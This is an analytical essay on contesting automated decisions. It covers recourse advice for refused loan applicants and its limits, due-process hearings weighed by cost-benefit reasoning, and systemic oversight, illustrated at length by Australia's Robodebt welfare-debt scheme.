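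Existing tools hid the problem by giving impossible advice. They could handle a rule about one feature, such as age never falling, but not rules that connect features, such as a person ageing two years while gaining two more years of account history. On the home equity data, the popular tool DiCE gave impossible advice to 42% of the people the XGBoost model refused. Ustun and colleagues' tool did so for 41% of those refused by logistic regression. A person could follow this advice for years before finding out that it was impossible.

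A lender can fix some of this fairly easily. On the home equity data, the XGBoost model and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could choose XGBoost and leave 22% of refused applicants without recourse instead of 31%. Changing a feature can help too. In one of Ustun and colleagues' audits, people lost recourse because the model used whether they had ever defaulted, and a lender could instead use whether they had defaulted recently. The lender has to look for these improvements, though, because it can't tell from its own records what it loses by missing them. It sees repayment only from people it approves, so someone the model always refuses can never show that she would have repaid.

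### Advice that stops working

Lenders update their models. If the bank changes its formula during the year the applicant spends repaying €1,670, gaining 20 points may require a larger repayment. According to *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025), Rawal and colleagues showed in 2020 that advice failed when models were updated on data from a later time or a different place. Others found that even retraining on the same data could invalidate it. Upadhyay and colleagues and several later groups responded with methods that look for advice likely to still work after such changes.

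König and colleagues study a harder case, in which the advice itself makes the model change. They imagine a company screening applicants for programming jobs with a model that has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Getting a degree makes people better at programming, but GitHub activity is mostly a sign that they are already good, and people can fake it with tools that post something every day. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many will be, and the activity will stop indicating skill. The next model will then give it no weight and reject the people who followed the advice.

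Researchers call the second kind of change gaming because it changes the prediction without changing the outcome being predicted. The applicant could do this by borrowing €1,670 from her brother to repay the bank's competitor. Her file would improve, but she would owe as much as before.

König and colleagues call a method of giving advice "performatively valid" if people who would be accepted by the old model after following the advice would also be accepted by the best updated model, however many of them reapply. They prove that, if no hidden factors affect several features at once, only two things can make a method fail this test. The method may recommend changing an effect, a feature that results from the quality the model predicts, as GitHub activity results from skill. Or effects may influence who gets which advice, even when the advice is about causes.

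The second problem is less obvious. In the paper's discouraging example, a company rejects applicants without a degree only if they also lack GitHub activity, which here indicates that they are not very self-reliant. The company tells those it rejects to get a degree, and they do. But they are still less self-reliant than other graduates, so a degree now indicates less than it did. Once these people make up 20% of the data, the best updated model rejects everyone with their new profile, including graduates who never needed the advice.

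König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice on simulated data and on real college records, where the model predicted first-year grades. The first was ordinary counterfactuals. The second was causal recourse, which looks for the easiest action that will probably change the prediction. The third, a version of causal recourse that König had helped to develop earlier, looks for the easiest action that will probably change the outcome itself, so that the person becomes qualified. After the model was updated on data that included people who had taken the advice, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% in the college setting for the first two kinds. For the third, it didn't change in any setting.

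The researchers in these experiments simulated how people would respond to advice, using a causal model they had fitted themselves, and set up the simulation so that changing an effect was always easier than changing a cause. The results therefore show how badly advice can fail, but not how often. I would put more weight on the recommendation that follows from the theory, which is to advise only changes that make the person better qualified.

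To follow that recommendation, the lender needs to know which features are causes, and it may have to give up accurate predictors that are only effects. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a year or two, even if its model changes. The promise would move the risk of an update from the applicant to the lender, which would then have a good reason to recommend only changes that make people better borrowers.

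### More approvals and more mistakes

Advice that makes applicants more likely to repay can still make a lender's decisions less accurate. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a model's error rate with and without recourse. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance of repaying. It makes about 10 mistakes, since about 10 of them would have repaid. The bank then tells all 100 how to reach the cut-off, and they do. The model is least certain at the cut-off, where a person has about a 50% chance of repaying, so the bank now makes about 50 mistakes.

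In what Fokkema and colleagues call the compliant case, people who reach the cut-off become as reliable as others who score the same. The bank approves all 100, about 50 default, and its mistakes rise from 10 to 50. In the defiant case, their chances of repaying stay at 10%, so about 90 default. Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word "gaming" for this because people may follow the advice in good faith and still be no more likely to repay. They prove that recourse raises the error rate in both cases if the original model was the best possible one and the advice takes people only as far as the cut-off. With imperfect models, the result usually holds if the model is reasonably accurate about the people it refuses.

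They then tested ten kinds of model on census data with three ways of generating advice, assuming the compliant case. Average error rose in 28 of the 30 combinations, though some increases were within the margin of error. For example, it rose from 21% to 30% with logistic regression and Wachter and colleagues' method.

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse isn't reliable enough for broad use. That seems too strong for the compliant case, because an error rate counts only the bank's mistakes. Before the advice, none of the 100 people had a loan, and about 10 could have repaid one. Afterwards, about 50 repay a loan, which is a large gain for them. The other 50 or so default, which may leave them worse off than a refusal would have. Whether the advice does more good than harm depends on how bad a default is compared with a missed loan, but the two are weighted equally in the error rate.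 Recourse is much harder to defend in the defiant case, where 90 people end up with debts they can't pay.

A bank could reduce these errors by advising people to aim well past the cut-off. If it recommended only changes that gave people a 95% chance of repaying, about 5 of the 100 would default. But people would have to do much more to follow this advice, and some would give up.

The bank could also protect itself by moving the cut-off. If it knows that anyone up to 5 points short will follow its advice, it can raise the cut-off from 20 to 25. People who score between 20 and 25 then have to raise their scores to get a loan they would previously have got at once. The same people end up with loans. In the compliant case there is some benefit, because they have become safer borrowers. In the defiant case, as Fokkema and colleagues show, the bank's accuracy is the same as it would have been without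 recourse, and the customers' effort achieves nothing. The applicant with 15 points, who was 5 short before the bank began to offer help, is now 10 short.

### What the advice takes for granted

Every method here relies on assumptions about what people can do and how hard it is for them. Kothari and colleagues note that this varies a great deal from person to person, and they cite a 2020 paper by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan on the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. The bank's applicant might find it easy to earn more but impossible to save, in which case the figures of 4 and 3 units would mislead her. Ustun and colleagues treat a move of one percentile as equally hard for every feature unless an expert supplies a better measure.

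A single action can also change more than one feature. Karimi and colleagues give the example of finding a better-paid job, which raises a person's income but resets her time with her employer. If the model gives points for long employment, she could lose as many points as she gains. A flipset can mislead in a similar way, because it lists only the features to change. Someone who makes those changes but also alters an unlisted feature may still be refused.

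Lenders can deal with some of this by asking applicants about their limits. Kothari and colleagues suggest letting people describe these in plain language. Ustun and colleagues suggest giving advice with a margin of safety, or listing what must stay the same for the advice to work. With enough care, a lender could probably give most refused applicants advice that they can follow, that suits their circumstances and that leaves them more likely to repay.

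Advice on how to get a better result is for people whom the lender was right to refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as changing both the decision and the fact behind it, so that someone who was unlikely to repay becomes likely to. The bank's applicant would pass if her file were correct, so she needs only the decision to change. But the methods that produce this advice all start from the file the bank holds, which includes someone else's missed payment. The cheapest plan they can offer her is to repay €1,670, which she would not need to do if the file were correct.

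## The case for a right to contest

The loan applicant needs the bank to listen when she says the missed payment isn't hers, and to reverse its refusal if she is right. Supporters of a right to contest think the law should secure this first. They draw mainly on American administrative law, where constitutional due process requires the state to give people notice and a fair chance to be heard when it takes something from them.

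### A cut that came with reasons

In the late 1960s, a group of New York City residents sued over how officials ended their welfare payments. The city then adopted a new procedure. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible first discussed the doubts with her. If a supervisor agreed that the payments should stop, the city sent her a letter giving the reasons, and she had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. She could send him a written statement but could not appear before him. If he agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped at once. She could have a full hearing before an independent state officer only after the payments stopped, and she would receive the missed payments if she won.

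In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York City's procedure for stopping welfare payments was unconstitutional. The Court found nothing wrong with the explanation, since a letter and a caseworker apparently told recipients the legal and factual grounds for the decision. The procedure was inadequate because recipients couldn't speak to the deciding official, give him evidence in person or question the witnesses against them before their payments stopped. The Court thought that most recipients lacked the education to make their case in writing and couldn't get professional help. It also thought that caseworkers couldn't safely be left to present a recipient's side because they had usually gathered the facts against her.

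The hearing also had to take place before benefits were cut, because back pay would come too late for someone who might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". It could be informal, and the state didn't have to supply a lawyer, but the official in charge had to be impartial and must not have taken part in the decision under review.

*Goldberg* is useful to supporters of a right to contest because New York had already done much of what advocates of explanation ask for. Recipients knew why the city wanted to stop their payments but had no adequate way to show that it was mistaken.

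Five years later, the federal judge Henry Friendly tried to say what a fair hearing consists of. Friendly (1975), in *Some Kind of Hearing*, listed ten elements, which Ballotpedia's *Learning Journey* sets out in this order:

1. An unbiased tribunal.
2. Notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it.
3. A chance to argue against the action.
4. The right to present evidence and call witnesses.
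5. The right to know the opposing evidence.
6. The right to cross-examine adverse witnesses.
7. A decision based only on the evidence presented.
8. The opportunity to have a lawyer.
9. A record of the evidence.
10. Written findings of fact and reasons.

The administrative law scholar Peter Strauss, whom Ballotpedia quotes, considers the list influential for its ranking as well as its content. Reasons appear in it twice. The second element is notice of the grounds for a proposed decision, which a person can answer before the decision is made, and the tenth is an explanation given afterward. A bank that sends an applicant a letter explaining her score has given her something like the tenth element, but she still has no chance to present evidence, and nobody has to base a decision on it.

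### Weighing a hearing against its cost

The Court soon limited *Goldberg*. A man named Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought his disability had ended. He wrote back disputing part of its account of his health and saying it already had enough evidence. The agency kept to its view, and the Social Security Administration ended his benefits. He sued, arguing that he should first have had a hearing like the one *Goldberg* required.

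He lost. The opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the agency reproduced as the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), tells courts to consider three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguards would require.

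Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so the Court expected that losing them would usually do less harm than losing welfare. It also expected a hearing to correct fewer mistakes than in welfare cases, since most disability decisions turned on written reports from doctors. Up to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed, but the Court gave this figure limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal.

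A common reading turns the three factors into a cost-benefit test, in which the state owes people a safeguard when

(e₀ − e₁) × H > c

- e₀ is the share of decisions that are wrong without the safeguard.
- e₁ is the share that are wrong with it.
- H is the average harm of a wrong decision.
- c is the cost of the safeguard per decision.

Suppose an agency uses software to cut 10,000 people's benefits, and 10% of the cuts are wrong. Each wrong cut does €3,000 of harm. The agency could hold a hearing in every case, at €150 each, which would lower the error rate to 4%. Or it could send everyone a letter explaining the decision, at €5 each, which would lower the rate to 9.5% because some people would spot and report mistakes.

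| | Hearing | Explanation letter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cuts prevented | 600 | 50 |
| Wrong cuts remaining | 400 | 950 |
| Harm avoided | €1,800,000 | €150,000 |
| Total cost | €1,500,000 | €50,000 |
| Harm avoided minus cost | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Harm avoided per euro spent | €1.20 | €3.00 |

Both the letter and the hearing pass the test. The letter avoids more harm per euro, so an agency with a small budget might start there, but the letter alone would leave 950 people wrongly without benefits. An agency that already sends letters should consider what hearings would add. If hearings still brought the error rate down to 4%, they would prevent another 550 wrong cuts and avoid €1.65 million of harm for €1.5 million, so they would still be worth holding.

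The result depends heavily on the stakes. With these error rates, a letter is worth sending if a wrong decision does more than €1,000 of harm, and a hearing is worth holding above €2,500. For a refused phone contract at €10 a month, the test would probably require neither. The result also depends on how good the hearings are. If they lowered the error rate only to 6%, they would avoid €1.2 million of harm, which is too little to pass the test.

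### What the calculation leaves out

The figures above count only the cost of holding the hearings. In *Mathews*, the Court also counted benefits paid to ineligible people while they wait, which the state can rarely recover. Of the 10,000 people in the example, 9,000 are rightly losing their benefits. If the agency kept paying them until their hearings, payments of about €33 each would wipe out the €300,000 surplus. An economist might object that these payments only transfer money from the state to the recipients, without using up any resources. The Court, citing Friendly, reasoned that welfare budgets are limited, so the payments may leave less money for people who deserve it.

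The test also adds up losses that fall on different people. When the agency saves €150 by skipping a hearing, each taxpayer saves a tiny amount, while the person it wrongly cuts off loses €3,000 that she may need for rent. One could give her loss more weight, and in *Goldberg* the Court came close to doing so by treating destitution as decisive. But the formula has no rule for how much weight to give it.

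The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw attacked the test in the year of the decision, in an article subtitled *Three Factors in Search of a Theory of Value* (1976). He argued that the Court valued procedures only for producing accurate decisions, and gave no weight to what people gain from taking part in decisions about themselves or to how demoralising it is to lose a benefit and then get it back. If two procedures were equally accurate but only one let people speak, an agency following the formula would choose the cheaper one. Mashaw thought that a theory of due process should also consider dignity and equality.

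The *Mathews* opinion is less mechanical than the formula. The Court said that financial cost alone could not settle the question, and that the essence of due process is notice of the case against a person and an "opportunity to meet it". Eldridge had most of that through written procedures. Before cutting his benefits, the agency told him its tentative view and its reasons, and its rules let claimants see everything in their files and respond in writing. So although the Court refused him a hearing, the procedure it approved gave him far more than a letter of explanation.

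Being heard also affects whether people accept a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler showing that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when authorities give them reasons they can understand. Abiri concludes that accurate systems can still lack legitimacy, which he defines as a widespread belief among people subject to power that its holders use it rightfully. He wants people to have what he calls a credible second look, with an impartial reviewer and remedies that can change the rules as well as the outcome.

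People may also accept a wrong decision more readily if someone has listened to them politely. A hearing that never changes the result could make an agency more popular without helping anyone it has wronged, so the case for a right to contest also depends on people being able to win.

### When software makes the decision

Hearings developed for decisions by officials, and Danielle Citron, a law professor, was among the first to ask what happens to them when computers decide. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that automation weakens both halves of due process, because people often get no meaningful notice of why the system decided as it did, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. A claimant could therefore have every item on Friendly's list and still lose because of that presumption.

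Automating a rule can also change it. US agencies normally make rules through a process that lets the public comment on a draft. Programmers then translate the rules into code, and Citron says they routinely alter the policy as they do so. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers of benefit systems embedded incorrect rules mostly by mistake or inattention, and that many systems kept no audit trail showing why they had cut off someone's benefits.

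Citron thinks the *Mathews* test handles such faults badly, because working out what a system does has a high fixed cost, while the benefits add up across everyone the system has wronged. Suppose an expert would charge €60,000 to examine the agency's code. Spending that much makes no sense for one claimant with €3,000 at stake. But if the fault has affected more than 20 such claimants, the total at stake exceeds the cost of the inspection, and if the fault caused 300 of the 1,000 wrong cuts, the inspection could avoid €900,000 of harm.

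In principle, the test can account for this, because the Court said in *Mathews* that procedures should reflect the risk of error across cases in general. A judge could therefore count all 300. But a judge with one claimant in front of her may not know how many others share the fault until someone pays for the inspection.

For this reason, Citron proposes an "inquisitorial model of quality control" to do some of what hearings no longer can, rather than only asking for more hearings. In an inquisitorial system, officials investigate the facts themselves instead of relying on two opposing sides to bring them out. For software, this would mean that agencies look for mistakes in their systems without waiting for complaints.

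Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that letting people challenge government decisions can reveal systemic errors, and Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that this can save money in the long run. If so, the worked example undervalues hearings, because it counts each corrected decision only once. A hearing that exposes a coding mistake could help everyone else the mistake affected, if the agency corrects their cases too.

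Individual challenges have exposed faulty matches before. Bellovin's *Contestability* cites *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), in which a court found a denial of due process after a state refused benefits because of a wrong database match. The loan applicant's bank made much the same mistake. Courts have also had to face the harder problems raised by systems whose workings are secret.

### What kind of right

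US proposals for regulating AI have mostly targeted whole systems, through audits and impact assessments. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for also giving individuals a right to contest, modelled on due process. They classify such rights by how much of the procedure the law fixes in advance and by whether it also provides substantive grounds for a challenge. The first feature separates contestation "rules", which specify details such as deadlines and the form of a complaint, from "standards", which grant only the right to contest and leave others to work out how (*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, 2025).

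Together these give four kinds of right, which a law for the bank's customers might express as follows:

| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | The bank must answer a written challenge within 30 days. | The bank must answer within 30 days and reverse any refusal that depended on a false record. |
| **Standard** | Customers may contest a refusal. | Customers may contest a refusal that is inaccurate or unfair. |

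Only the top right version specifies both when the applicant will get an answer and what she must show to win. Under the top left one, the bank could reply on the 29th day that it has considered her letter and stands by its decision. But detailed rules can be too narrow. If the law lists false records as the only ground for a challenge, it won't help someone whose records are correct but who thinks the formula treats them unfairly. A standard leaves room for complaints that lawmakers did not foresee, although an applicant may have to go to court to find out whether it covers hers.

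Kaminski and Urban compare four existing systems, including the US system for disputing credit card charges and the European right in Article 22(3) of the GDPR. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22(3) gives that person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and "to contest the decision". If a national law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

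The article sets no deadline, procedure or grounds, so it belongs in the bottom left of the table. It also doesn't specify what the human who intervenes must check. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) finds that laws such as the GDPR often leave unclear how contesting should work in practice, and that people still face unclear routes of appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a distinction in administrative law between merits review, which considers the facts, law and policy to determine whether the decision was right, and judicial review, which determines only whether the process was lawful. The applicant needs a merits review, since the bank may have followed its process perfectly but used a false record.

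What a loan applicant must be told about a decision depends on what she is allowed to argue against it. In *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, Mostowy (2020) argues that the right to contest implies a right to an explanation of the particular decision. He models the form of that explanation on cross-examination, and favours counterfactuals and explanations obtained by experimenting with the system. This makes sense up to a point. A lawyer tests a witness by asking what he would have said if the facts had been slightly different, and the applicant could test the bank's model by removing a missed payment from her record and seeing whether the decision changes.

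But she would also need to know which rules the bank had to follow. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that methods for explaining a decision don't reveal whether it complied with the relevant rules. The bank might correctly explain that her payment history cost her 15 points without mentioning that it had a duty to check that the history was hers.

### Private companies and people with nothing to lose

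American due process would not help the applicant. The Court said in *Mathews* that due process constrains "governmental decisions" that deprive people of "liberty" or "property" interests, but the bank is a private company and she never had the loan. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, by contrast, were already receiving benefits, and a statute entitled everyone who qualified to them. Many decisions that employers, landlords and insurers make with AI fall outside the doctrine for the same reasons.

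Supporters answer that the reasons for due process apply beyond the cases the constitutional rule covers. Mostowy describes a man who had driven for Uber for two years, with high ratings, when its software flagged his account. The company ended his work, told him only that he was accused of "fraudulent activities", and did not give him the meeting he asked for. He also had to defend his driver's licence before the city government. A public employee in his position could have demanded a hearing, and losing the job presumably hurt him as much as it would have hurt that employee.

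Legislatures can create a right to contest where the Constitution does not. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) extends due process to the private scoring of borrowers, workers and tenants, and the GDPR already covers companies. But in a hearing inside a company, unlike one before an independent officer, the company judges its own decision. Abiri adds that appeals can make a company's decisions less arbitrary without justifying its power to make them. A law that lets applicants complain only to the bank would therefore be much weaker than one that also lets them take an unanswered complaint to an ombudsman or a court.

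Companies might also offer people a benefit for giving up the right. A lender could offer a slightly lower interest rate to customers who agree to accept its software's decisions as final. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) objects that vulnerable people should not be induced to surrender basic rights, even if someone calculates that they would be better off. The cost-benefit reading of *Mathews* doesn't easily explain what is wrong with the lender's offer. Mashaw's concern for dignity explains it better, although anyone relying on it has to say why adults shouldn't be free to accept.

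### Who pays and who has to complain

An agency can reduce the cost of hearings, the most common objection to them, by holding them only for people who ask. The worked example assumes a hearing for every person, but *Goldberg* required one only for those who wanted it, and New York itself argued that most people accepted their cuts without a challenge. Suppose that half of the 1,000 people whom the agency would wrongly cut off ask for a hearing, and so do 1,500 of the 9,000 others. The agency then holds 2,000 hearings for €300,000. If the hearings correct 60% of the mistakes they review, as in the original example, they prevent 300 wrong cuts and avoid €900,000 of harm. That is €3 of avoided harm for every euro spent, the same as the letter, and the hearings help six times as many people.

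The surplus is now €600,000, so the agency could also pay the 1,500 people who were rightly cut off up to €400 each while they wait. The Court warned in *Mathews* that most people will ask for a hearing if benefits continue until it is held. An agency might discourage this by deciding quickly, and the Court in *Goldberg* suggested prompt hearings and better use of staff. But the savings depend on people with good cases being more likely to ask for a hearing than people with bad ones. If both groups asked at the same rate, each euro would avoid only €1.20 of harm, as before.

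People with good cases may well not come forward. The Court observed in *Goldberg* that someone who has lost her income has to concentrate on getting through the day, which makes it harder to seek redress. The people whom a wrong decision hurts most may therefore be the least able to challenge it. They may also have the fewest means of challenging it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows what the decision was based on, but she can't verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it.

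A law can shift some of this burden by continuing benefits until the hearing, as in *Goldberg*, providing free advisers, and requiring the decision maker to prove its case. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that whoever operates an AI system should have to show that a contested decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. Under that rule, the applicant would only have to say that the missed payment wasn't hers, and the bank would have to find out whose it was. This seems reasonable, since the bank can ask the lender that reported the payment, while she may not know which lender it was.

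All these measures start to work once someone complains. In the example with hearings on request, 700 people remain wrongly without benefits. Two hundred of them had a hearing and lost, so better hearings or advisers might help them, but the other 500 never asked for a hearing.

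## The case for oversight that does not wait for individuals

In the last example, 500 people wrongly went without benefits because they never asked for a hearing. Some writers argue that oversight shouldn't depend on anyone asking, because explanations and appeals leave the work of challenging a decision to the person it harmed. Explanations and appeals also deal with one case at a time, so they can miss a fault spread over thousands of cases.

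### The limits of looking inside

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency. One is that disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it. Their example is data brokers, the companies that buy and sell personal information, which have so far withstood calls for openness. An organisation can also hide the important facts by handing over hundreds of reams of paper. Even complete access may not be enough to explain what a system did. Google's engineers could inspect all of the company's photo software and still couldn't say precisely why it had tagged Black people as gorillas.

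Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency puts a heavy burden on individuals, who have to find information about a system, interpret it and work out why it matters. They would rather examine the whole system, including the people and institutions around the code. In the loan example, someone who studied only the bank's formula would find nothing wrong with it, because the fault lay with whoever put another person's missed payment on the applicant's file.

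### Faults that one person cannot see

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale apply a similar argument to European data protection law. They compare explanations with online consent, where people tick a box to accept a privacy policy that few of them read. The law treats this as a choice, although it gives people almost no control. Edwards and Veale fear a similar "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use even a good explanation.

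They add that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while the harm often comes from how a system classifies groups. Suppose that 12% of the agency's benefit cuts are wrong for people born abroad and 8% for everyone else. A woman born abroad could receive a perfect explanation of her own case and learn nothing about this gap. An auditor who rechecked 1,000 cuts from each group would expect to find about 120 wrong ones among people born abroad and 80 among everyone else. If the error rates were actually equal, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in 300 such audits.

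Some people don't know that a decision was made about them. If software never shows someone a job advertisement, for example, she has no refusal to ask about. In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale ask whether people need a "right to better decisions" instead of a right to an explanation.

### Checking a rule without publishing it

Companies often refuse to disclose their models because they want to protect trade secrets or customers' data. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a way for outsiders to check that a company followed its own rule without seeing the rule. For the bank, it would work roughly like this:

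1. Before it takes any applications, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its formula. This is a string of characters computed from the formula and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the formula from the string, and the bank can't later produce a different formula that matches it.
2. For each applicant, the bank publishes similar commitments to her data and her result.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the committed formula, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result. The proof reveals nothing else.

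The bank could then no longer use a harsher formula for some customers, or swap formulas after a complaint. The records also provide evidence for later review, according to the abstract of a talk on the method, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* (Max Planck Institute for Informatics). A judge who ordered the bank to reveal its formula could check that it was the one the bank had used.

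But the method can't show whether the formula is lawful or the data is accurate. The bank could prove that it had calculated the loan applicant's score correctly even though the missed payment was someone else's.

### Preventing harm and repairing it together

Supporters of systemic oversight want someone to test systems before use. Edwards and Veale think European law already provides a way to do this. Under the GDPR, an organisation that plans to use automated processing to make significant decisions about people must first assess the risks. If the assessment indicates a high risk, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before launch, and the authority can ban the system temporarily or permanently.

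Edwards and Veale would also let regulators and campaign groups examine a system's accuracy and bias "in the round", instead of only helping individuals fight particular decisions. They suggest certifying the software, or the whole process in which people use it, with different standards for sectors such as housing and tax.

A collective remedy covers everyone harmed by the same fault. One version is the super-complaint, which lets an organisation such as a consumer group complain on behalf of many people. The case for collective remedies is partly that claimants can share costs. For example, 300 claimants could split the €60,000 inspection of the agency's code for €200 each. Collective remedies can also reach people who don't know they have a claim, as long as those people don't have to come forward.

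A bank can approve a loan late, but some harms can't be repaired, such as a year that someone spent hungry or in fear of debt collectors because of an agency's error. If a system could do such harm, only safeguards that work before the decision are useful, and if none is reliable enough, that is an argument for a ban. For such cases, Ananny and Crawford suggest asking whether anyone should build a system if even people with a full view of it can't account for its failures.

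### How Robodebt invented debts

The main evidence for this view is Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme. The government wanted to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and averaged people's yearly earnings from tax office records, although their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight.

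Suppose a student can receive A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 in that fortnight. (These rates are invented.) She works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Then the job ends, and she claims A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She has followed the rules and owes nothing, but averaging gives a different answer:

1. Her yearly income is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000.
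2. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight.
3. On that income her benefit should have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75.
4. She therefore seems to have received A$425 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,525.

Averaging has assigned half her wages to months when she earned nothing. To disprove the debt, she would need to show when she earned the money, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier. The scheme wrongly claimed almost A$2 billion from about 450,000 people, according to the magazine Information Age.

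Before the scheme launched, in January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services warned the department developing it that the law would have to change, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging to decide people's entitlements, and the official inquiry later found the proposal misleading.

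### Rulings that helped one person at a time

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Professor Terry Carney, first ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous other first-tier rulings that rejected averaging. The scheme continued for more than two years after Carney's first ruling.

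These rulings could cancel an appellant's debt, but they didn't bind the department in anyone else's case. The tribunal's first-tier hearings were private and most of their results went unpublished, so the next person with an averaged debt usually had no ruling to cite. The department could have appealed and obtained a judgment that settled the law. Instead, it accepted its losses and kept raising debts in the same way.

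If 1% of the 450,000 people had appealed and all of them had won, the department would have lost only 4,500 debts and kept 445,500.

### How the scheme ended

In 2019 Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. That November, the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and the court then declared her debt invalid. The scheme ended in 2020, after the court's finding, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by a later government.

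A class action followed. The government conceded that it had no proper legal basis for the averaged debts. It withdrew about A$1.763 billion of them and promised to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. It paid most of the refunds in late 2020. The settlement added about A$112 million, calculated much like interest on the money people had repaid, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*.

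In 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, an official inquiry with the power to compel evidence. It obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

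The evidence it uncovered led to the class action being reopened. In June 2026 the Federal Court set aside the first settlement and approved a new one, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, on top of the earlier payments. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, which seems to include the debts it withdrew. The new payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

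Even this remedy required people to act. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), group members had to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their right to claim compensation. Only 125,000 of the 450,000 people registered, though some of the rest may not have been eligible. The government could presumably have found many of the others in its own records.

### Why the tribunal failed and the court succeeded

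Robodebt shows that an agency can lose individual cases for years without changing what it does. The tribunal revealed the systemic error in 2017, but almost nobody outside those cases benefited, which weakens the argument for relying on challenges to reveal such errors.

Contesting decisions can still be useful. Amato, like the people in the tribunal cases, was one person disputing one debt, but her case was in a court, and the government couldn't treat the court's public judgment as a matter between itself and one claimant. A law requiring the department either to appeal Carney's ruling or to stop averaging for everyone might have ended the scheme in 2017.

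Systemic oversight did not do much better at the time. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme on its own initiative, which is the kind of inquiry that supporters of this view want, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) listed the Ombudsman, the information regulator, the tribunal and the government's lawyers among the checks that "did not or could not" stop it.

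The Royal Commission is better evidence for systemic oversight. Before it began, the class action had secured A$112 million in compensation. Evidence the commission found helped secure another A$475 million. But the commission began almost three years after the government had stopped relying on averaging alone, too late to prevent the harm.

Testing before use might have prevented Robodebt. Officials could have taken a few hundred people whose fortnightly earnings they could verify, averaged their incomes and counted the false debts that resulted. Kroll and colleagues' method, which checks that a rule is applied consistently, would not have helped, because a department that wrongly averages everyone's income is applying its rule consistently. The 2015 warnings suggest that a test does little good unless the tester can stop the launch.

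### What auditors miss

An audit works best on faults that recur. Suppose the bank has 10,000 files, and 50 of them contain somebody else's missed payment. An auditor who picks 100 files at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 50. The loan applicant has a 1% chance of being in the sample. Even if the auditor opens her file, he may see nothing wrong, because the bank has copied the credit database correctly. He would have to ask her to find out that the missed payment isn't hers.

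Auditors can also come to depend on the organisations they examine. Edwards and Veale, who favour certification, warn that privacy seals have a poor record on this. TrustE and similar schemes vouched for companies under Safe Harbor, the arrangement for sending personal data from Europe to the United States, without securing European standards of privacy. Edwards and Veale also expect some companies to treat risk assessments as form-filling, and note that data protection authorities were already struggling with their existing work.

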